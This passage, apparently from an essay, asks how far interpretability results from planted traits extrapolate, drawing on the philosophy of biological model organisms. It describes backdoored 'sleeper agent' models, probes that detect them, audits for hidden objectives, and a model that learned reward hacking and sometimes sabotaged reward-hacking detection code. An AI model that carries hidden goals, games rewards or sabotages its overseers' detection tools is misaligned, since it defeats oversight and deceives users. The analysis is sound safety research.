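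One complication is that the autoencoders had only 4,096 units for the 16,384 features, which makes them more likely to blend several features into one unit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this because they expect real models to have more features than any autoencoder has units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this complication by planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and giving each autoencoder 3,200 units and the correct average number of active features.

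An autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well while learning the wrong features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible in that setting. Another type recovered only three of the 3,200 features but still reproduced about two thirds of the variance.

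Researchers could measure that gap only because the features were planted. Korznikov and colleagues then looked for signs of the same problem in real language models by holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values throughout training. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. These results show that the usual scores would hardly reveal it if normal autoencoders found the wrong features in real models, though they don't prove that this happens. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses planted features to test whether each score rises when an autoencoder recovers more of them.

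### Do two networks share an algorithm?

The disputes over clocks and pizzas, and over sparse and dense models, were about whether two networks work in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to tell without first working out what either network does.

To test whether two networks run the same algorithm, researchers make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks run the same algorithm, the two outcomes should be about equally likely. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the algorithms probably differ. The resulting score, called congruity, is near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second.

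To calibrate it, they used the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hard-coded six solutions, four that sort the list and two that count, and used the InterpBench technique to make 100 different models from each. Models with the same solution had high congruity. Models with different sorting methods had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting models. A graded score is helpful because people disagree about how finely to distinguish algorithms.

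The calibration is good evidence that congruity can distinguish algorithms when architectures vary. But training pushed all 100 models in a group to match the same compiled original, so they may resemble one another more than models that learned the same algorithm independently would.

Sun and Toneva next compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on identifying indirect objects. Earlier work had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This is consistent with the earlier work, but the families also differ in training data and design, either of which could have produced the gap. A harder test would use two models from one family that solve a task differently, or two from different families that solve it the same way.

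### What passing and failing are worth

Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". An unreliable tool can also pass an easy benchmark, because the planted mechanisms are small, tidy and suited to its assumptions. Suppose a tool has an even chance of being reliable on ordinary models, and that reliable tools pass the benchmark 95% of the time and unreliable ones 60%. Passing then raises the probability that the tool is reliable from 0.5 to only about 0.61, while failing lowers it to about 0.11.

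That asymmetry depends on the benchmark being sound. If odd features of the planted models, such as very small gradients, would make a reliable tool fail 20% of the time, failure lowers the probability that the tool is reliable only to about 0.33. Gupta and colleagues say that methods that can't find the right circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results on large models. That is probably true for most failures, but small gradients could also make a reliable tool fail. Before giving up on a tool, a researcher should check whether it also fails on models in which the same algorithm was planted by a different method.

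A tool's success on a benchmark would be stronger evidence if the benchmark included mechanisms that break the tool's assumptions, for example by splitting a variable between two heads or using one head for two functions. The benchmark should also include decoys, like the models in the earlier example that copy text without an induction head. The six solutions to the number-list task could serve as a first test set. A tool that reported sorting in all six would score perfectly on the four that sort, and its error would show only on the two that solve the task by counting.

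## Model organisms and the problem of extrapolation

A tool that reliably finds planted mechanisms may still miss mechanisms that developed on their own. Biologists face a similar problem when they study flies and mice to learn about people, and philosophers have long argued about when such inferences are sound. AI researchers have borrowed the biologists' term "model organism" for a model that they give a trait, such as a hidden goal, in order to study that trait.

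### What makes an organism representative

In biology, a model organism is a non-human species, such as the mouse, fruit fly or zebrafish, that researchers study intensively in the hope that their findings will apply to other species. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, distinguish a model organism's representational target, which is the phenomenon under study, from its representational scope, which is the range of organisms to which researchers expect the results to apply. In the late 1600s, for example, Marcello Malpighi studied frog lungs, which are much simpler in structure than mammal lungs. His target was how lungs work, and his scope included mammals.

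Experiments that show how frogs breathe can't show whether mammals breathe the same way. Ankeny and Leonelli compare claims about the scope of such findings to a promissory note, because the evidence for them often has to come from outside the research project.

They also use the term "model organism" more strictly than many biologists do. Researchers may choose an experimental organism because it suits one question, whereas a model organism is a standardized species that they study as a whole, with many methods, so that they can compare it with other species. A language model with a single planted trait is closer to an experimental organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) reports a similar view from Hardalupas, who classes neural networks that stand in for animal minds as "Krogh organisms". The name comes from the physiologist August Krogh, who picked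 animals that made a particular problem easy to study. He worked with tortoises, for instance, because their windpipe divides high in the neck, which makes it easier to study each lung separately, and not because they were typical animals.

Standardization makes experiments easier to repeat, but it can narrow their scope. *Rachel A Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, Model Organisms*, a review of their later book in BJPS Review of Books, objects that Ankeny and Leonelli acknowledge how little laboratory strains resemble their wild relatives without explaining how this limits what researchers can learn from the strains. A result from nearly identical mice in identical cages may not carry over to people, because people and their surroundings vary widely. The same worry applies to a trait that researchers plant in a model with one uniform set of training examples.

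### Specimens and analogues

Levy and Currie (2015), in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that scientists reason from a fruit fly in a different way from how they reason from a set of equations. Their example of a theoretical model comes from the mathematician Vito Volterra. During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic almost stopped, and the marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona found that predatory fish had become relatively more common. Volterra explained this with two equations for the numbers of prey, V, and predators, P:

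dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, a is the rate at which predators catch them, b is the rate at which caught prey become new predators, and m is the predators' death rate. The populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of m/(ab) for prey and r/a for predators. Fishing that removes both at a rate f lowers r by f and raises m by f, so the averages become (m + f)/(ab) and (r − f)/a. When fishing stops, the average number of prey therefore falls and the average number of predators rises, as D'Ancona had observed.

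Volterra chose every feature of this system, and his conclusion about the Adriatic depends on an analogy, namely that real fish populations share its structure. Biologists, by contrast, collected the first laboratory fruit flies from the wild. They have since bred and modified the flies but still treat them as specimens of a larger class. Levy and Currie call the resulting inference empirical extrapolation. It extends a result from one member of the class to the others, given evidence that the class is uniform in the relevant respect.

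Evidence that species share a mechanism can be circumstantial. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a nerve impulse travels, mainly from experiments on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. Earlier work had shown that sodium and potassium affected excitable tissue similarly in frogs, crustaceans and even algae. Hodgkin and Huxley took this coarse similarity as a reason to think the detailed mechanism might also be shared.

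Shared ancestry can also justify extrapolation without a direct comparison of the trait, because related species tend to keep traits from their common ancestor. The colossal squid weighs about half a ton and lives in deep, cold water, and nobody has been able to measure the metabolism of a live one. In 2010 Rosa and Seibel estimated it from smaller squid in the same family. Their estimate suggested that the colossal squid needs much less food than other top predators in its waters, and so probably waits for its prey instead of chasing it.

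Some philosophers think that Levy and Currie's distinction is too sharp. Lorenzo Sartori's *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations* defends the view that model organisms represent other organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that showing a particular result to be accurate requires a specific account of how a property of the model corresponds to a property of the target, not just a general reason to trust the species. Both sides can therefore agree that the success of mice in one field doesn't justify every conclusion drawn from mice.

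Levy and Currie also accept that an organism can serve as a theoretical model. In 2012, for example, Ratcliff and colleagues bred yeast under conditions that favoured larger size until it formed many-celled clumps. They wanted to know how multicellular life could evolve, and did not claim to have learned anything specific to yeast.

A network with hand-set weights is like Volterra's equations, because its designer chose every part. An ordinary small language model is more like a specimen of language models in general. A model with a planted trait is a mixture of the two, since ordinary training produced most of it but someone designed the trait under study.

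### The extrapolator's circle

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, doubt that shared ancestry justifies as much extrapolation from animals to people as biologists have wanted. They accept that animals are a good source of hypotheses about people. But they argue that animal experiments can test such a hypothesis only if the same causes operate in both species and no difference between the species affects the result.

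Mammals excrete phenol, a toxic substance, after attaching another molecule to it. Humans attach sulphate to about 80% of it and glucuronic acid to about 12%. In rats the figures are about 45% and 40%, while pigs attach glucuronic acid to about 95%. All three species excrete phenol, but they process it in different ways, so a shared function doesn't show a shared mechanism.

LaFollette and Shanks also use this example against arguments from ancestry, claiming that humans are more closely related to pigs than to rats. That part of the example fails, because geneticists now think humans are closer to rats. The comparison LaFollette and Shanks make between rats and mice is better. The two species are closely related, but tests for whether a chemical causes cancer gave the same result in both for only 70% of substances.

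Their figures for rats and humans show how a test can seem excellent and provide almost no evidence. They quote a claim that all of about thirty known human carcinogens also cause cancer in rats at high doses. But in one study, 19 out of 20 substances that were probably not carcinogenic in people also caused cancer in rats. A positive result in rats therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. This figure is rough, because it relies on only 20 substances and some of them may be human carcinogens after all. Anyone who looked only at the thirty successes would have missed the problem. A method that finds every planted trait could be just as uninformative if it also reports the trait in most ordinary models.

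LaFollette and Shanks argue that anyone who knew enough about the human mechanism to be sure it matched the animal's would already know most of what the animal was supposed to reveal. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) gives a minimal case in which, in the model, X causes Z and Z causes Y. To confirm that the target works the same way, a researcher shows that X causes Z and Z causes Y there too. That alone establishes that X leads to Y in the target, so the model wasn't needed.

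An experiment on a model organism can be a severe test of what happens in that organism, unlike a search for an induction head in a network whose weights were set by hand to include one, which is guaranteed to succeed. But researchers can justify applying the result to the target only once they know enough about the target that they no longer need the result.

### Comparing only the doubtful stages

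Steel's way out is comparative process tracing. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, quote its two steps:

1. Learn the mechanism in the model organism, stage by stage.
2. Compare it with the target's mechanism only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ significantly.

Researchers need some information about the target, but if they choose the right stages to compare, they need less than it would take to answer the question directly. A difference early in a chain of causes matters only if it changes something later. If every influence on the outcome has to pass through one late stage, called a bottleneck, then comparing the model and the target at that stage covers everything before it.

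Steel's worked example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by mould that grows on food. It causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are resistant. People exposed to it had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Feeding aflatoxin to volunteers would have been unethical, so researchers needed to know whether humans were more like rats or more like mice.

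Rats first convert aflatoxin into a reactive product, a step called phase I metabolism. Phase II normally makes such products harmless. Any product that is not neutralized can bind to DNA and cause a particular mutation, which researchers found in cancer-promoting genes of exposed rats but not of unexposed ones.

| Stage | Mice | Rats | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I produces the reactive product | Yes, at a higher rate | Yes | Yes |
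| Phase II makes it harmless | Extremely well | Much less well | Much less well |
| The characteristic mutation appears | Not part of the comparison | Yes, in living animals | Yes, in cells in a dish |
| Tumours follow | Resistant | Yes | The question |

Comparing phase I alone would have suggested that all three species were at similar risk. The difference that protects mice comes in phase II, where humans resemble rats, so Steel concludes that the rat is the better guide.

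*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, notes that human cells had more aflatoxin bound to their DNA than rat cells did, so the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in people. But the rat cells were in living animals and the human cells were in a dish. Trott points out that a sceptic would also want to see rat cells in a dish, in case the setting explained the difference.

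### Does this escape the circle?

Howick and colleagues say that it doesn't. Researchers established the similarity at each stage by studying human material, and Howick and colleagues argue that those studies made the work on rats redundant. They also object that the human evidence came from blood samples, not from health outcomes.

The second objection weakens the first. The human samples could show how human tissue processes aflatoxin, which the rats couldn't, but the rats were needed to show that this processing leads to tumours in a living body. So the rats weren't redundant. The argument assumes that the last step, from mutation to tumour, is similar in rats and people, and nobody could observe that step directly.

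Howick and colleagues are more persuasive when they ask how researchers know they have found the bottleneck. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs reduce these extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking one of two such drugs died of a disturbed heart rhythm or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs evidently caused deaths by a route doctors hadn't suspected, so checking the supposed bottleneck misled them.

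A mechanism can also behave differently once the rest of the body is involved. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St John's wort boosts enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. In a clinical study, it didn't seem to lower the concentration of certain steroids, presumably because something else compensated. The same problem arises in language models when later parts of the model compensate for an attention head that a researcher has ablated.

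Khosrowi finds a limit that applies even when researchers have identified the stages correctly. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some already had cancer, so the question was whether the exposure had caused the cancer. He calls this attributive extrapolation. Predictive extrapolation concerns something that hasn't happened yet in the target, so researchers lack the usual data. For example, free bed nets reduce malaria if people hang them, but in some places people have used them for fishing. In a region where nobody has a net, researchers have no records of how people use nets to compare with records from elsewhere.

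Researchers can still examine parts of the chain without a full trial in the new region. They can test whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. People's answers may be unreliable, but they give some information about the doubtful stage.

### What planted traits borrow from biology

AI researchers use the label "model organism" for several things. Gao and colleagues, for instance, have applied it to their sparse transformers. The essay *on model organisms* asks researchers to be clear about whether they are studying a commercial model to learn about language models in general, an intervention to learn its effects, or a model with a certain property to learn about that property.

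These aims need different amounts of extrapolation. If researchers plant a hidden goal in a model and find that the usual safety training fails to remove it, they have shown that this can happen. As with the clumping yeast, nobody has to show that the model resembles any other. Researchers do need to extrapolate to conclude that a detector will catch hidden goals that no one planted, or that such goals will survive training as often as planted ones.

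Biologists can often appeal to shared ancestry to justify extrapolating from one species to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that AI systems share no evolutionary history with the animals they are sometimes meant to stand for, which makes their representational scope unclear. Two language models have more in common with each other, since they usually have similar architectures and learned from similar text. If researchers fine-tune one model in two ways, both versions come from the same original, which is a good reason to expect them to share whatever it had before the fine-tuning, such as the way it represents names or grammar.

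Coming from the same original model is not a reason to expect two copies to share a trait that researchers added afterwards. If one copy acquires a hidden goal from training designed to instil it, and another acquires one as a side effect of other training, neither inherited the goal from the original. The two goals may resemble each other only in the behaviour that led researchers to give them the same name. LaFollette and Shanks's warning about phenol applies here too.

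Biologists also plant material in their model organisms, as when they make "humanized" mice by putting human cells or tissue into mice whose immune systems they have suppressed. But those cells came from the species the researchers want to understand. Researchers who plant deception in a language model rarely have a naturally deceptive model to take it from.

### Probes for a planted backdoor

The best-known planted traits are backdoors, which make a model behave badly only when a certain cue appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

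Anthropic researchers then tried to detect it from the inside, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They didn't use any examples of the bad behaviour or any knowledge of the cue. They gave the model a short exchange in which a user asks whether it is doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

v = h(yes) − h(no)

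The researchers used the direction v as a probe by computing the dot product h · v for a new prompt with activations h. They took a high score as a sign that the model was about to misbehave. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen case of normal behaviour. Guessing gives 50%, and the best probes scored above 99%.

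The experiment wasn't circular as a test on those models. The researchers had planted the behaviour, but they hadn't trained the models to represent it along v, so the probes could have failed. It is uncertain whether the result extends to other models. The researchers warned that their method of inserting the backdoors might have made the backdoors unusually easy to detect, and that a model which became deceptive naturally might not represent its behaviour so clearly.

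This concern is plausible because backdoor training uses many examples that differ mainly in whether the cue is present and whether the behaviour is bad. The model may fit them most easily by forming one strong internal distinction between the two cases. A trait that developed from varied training data might not depend on a single distinction like this.

### An audit with a hidden answer

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested people as well as methods in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model tended to do whatever it had learned that reward models wrongly prefer, even when this made its answers worse for the user. It also acted on some supposed preferences that its training had described but never rewarded, which suggests that it had acquired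 a general objective and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, didn't find it.

The audit is good evidence that auditors can uncover an objective they don't know in advance. It is also a much more realistic test than asking whether a probe separates cases that somebody has already labelled. But the researchers instilled the objective using text about the flaws of reward models, which may have helped the auditors, because someone who searched the training data could find a description of the objective. If an objective arises as a side effect of training, there may be no document that mentions it. The successful teams' access to the training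 data might then be much less useful, although access to the weights could still help.

A fair test of this would repeat the audit on a model whose training data never states its objective. The difference in teams' success rates would show how much they had relied on the planted text.

### Readable traces of fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that planting can leave marks that have nothing to do with the trait itself. Researchers often create model organisms by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues compared such models with the originals on random text, and averaged the difference in activations at one of the first few positions:

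δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

Although random text has no connection with the fine-tuning, δ measured on it still revealed what the fine-tuning was about. When the researchers added a multiple of δ to the activations as the model wrote, it produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data. For example, if someone had trained a model on false claims about baking, δ measured on football reports could make it write about cakes.

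The traces appeared in models from three families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and for several kinds of planted trait, including false beliefs and a word the model was supposed to keep secret. Minder and colleagues also gave the differences to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. This agent did far better than agents that could only question the model.

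Overfitting is the suspected cause of the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model. When every training example is about baking, a model can lower its error by always leaning towards baking, because nothing in the data penalizes it for doing so in other contexts. Consistent with this, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces.

A detection method that succeeds on narrowly fine-tuned models may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning data rather than the intended trait. For example, if a tool reports that a model has a secret objective concerning baking, but would report the same for a model fine-tuned on honest baking recipes, it has detected the subject of the training data. The honest model is a good control because it was also narrowly fine-tuned but did not acquire the trait. Researchers can also mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning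 data to weaken the traces, then test whether the tool still works. This check is imperfect because the mixing may weaken the trait too, so if the tool stops working, they would have to confirm that the model still behaves as intended.

### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can also look for traits that arise on their own. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. They gave a pretrained model information about such tricks and trained it on programming tasks used in Anthropic's training, chosen because a model could cheat on them.

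The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to do things that the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious requests and reasoning about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The cheating was partly built in, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks worked. Olsson and colleagues similarly made induction heads easier to form by smearing the keys. But nobody had trained the model to commit sabotage, so the sabotage is evidence of what this kind of training can produce. It is uncertain how often sabotage would appear in a model that had to discover the tricks for itself.

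One result suggests that planted and unplanted misbehaviour can respond to training in similar ways. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the cheating model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks. The backdoored models had also kept their bad behaviour in some situations after safety training. This is encouraging for using planted traits to predict what safety training will miss, but similar outcomes don't show that the same mechanism produces both kinds of behaviour. Both might persist because safety training never covers the situations in which they occur.

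Another result has no obvious counterpart in the backdoored models. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The sabotage therefore depended on how the training had framed the cheating. Researchers could plant sabotage directly and match how often it occurred, but this remedy might make no difference to their model.

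### Tracing the process for a probe

Comparative process tracing can show what is needed to extend the result about backdoor probes to a model like this one. The claim to extrapolate is that the probe's score rises when a model is about to misbehave. In the backdoored models, a cue triggers whatever internal changes lead to bad behaviour, these changes make the activations differ along the direction v, and that difference raises the score.

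| Stage | Planted backdoor | Misbehaviour from reward hacking | Likely to differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A fixed cue, such as a year | The situation, such as a task the model can cheat on | Yes |
| How far activations shift along v | A large shift | Has to be measured | Yes |
| How the probe turns activations into a score | Dot product with v | Dot product with v | No |

The shift along v is a bottleneck because the probe's score depends only on the component of the activations along v. The probe's formula guarantees this, whereas doctors wrongly assumed that the drugs could affect survival only through extra heartbeats. Researchers can therefore compare the cheating model with the backdoored one without knowing why the cheating model misbehaves. They need to measure how far its activations shift along v when it cheats, compared with when it does similar tasks honestly.

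The size of the shift matters a great deal. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUROC of 99% corresponds to a gap of about 3.3 standard deviations. If misbehaviour that arose naturally produced a gap a third as large, the AUROC would fall to about 78%. A monitor with that accuracy would either miss many cases or raise a great many false alarms.

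Howick and colleagues would object that measuring the shift in the cheating model tests the probe directly on natural misbehaviour, which makes the backdoored models redundant. This would be right if researchers only wanted to detect cheating, but they can usually recognize cheating by reading the code. They want the probe for deception that they can't recognize. Cheating is comparable to the human cells in a dish because it arises without planting but isn't quite the behaviour of interest, while the backdoors are covert but planted. If a probe worked on both, researchers would have more reason to expect it to work on covert misbehaviour that nobody planted than if it worked on only one. They would still be assuming that covert misbehaviour shifts activations along v in much the same way as open cheating does.

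Two controls would make the comparison more convincing. Researchers should match the honest and dishonest cases for difficulty, because cheating may be more common on hard tasks and the probe might only be detecting difficulty. They should also train new backdoored models with plenty of ordinary text mixed in. If the behaviour stayed the same but the gap along v shrank, that would be strong evidence that the original accuracy came partly from how the researchers planted the backdoor.

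For a future model whose deception nobody has yet observed, the extrapolation is predictive in Khosrowi's sense, and there are no cases in which to measure the shift. Researchers could still test part of the chain, as they can test an insecticide on local mosquitoes before anyone has a net. They could check whether v separates descriptions of dangerous and harmless actions in the new model. If it doesn't, they would have little reason to trust the probe there. A clear separation would show that the model represents the distinction, but the model might still deceive people without its activations shifting along v.
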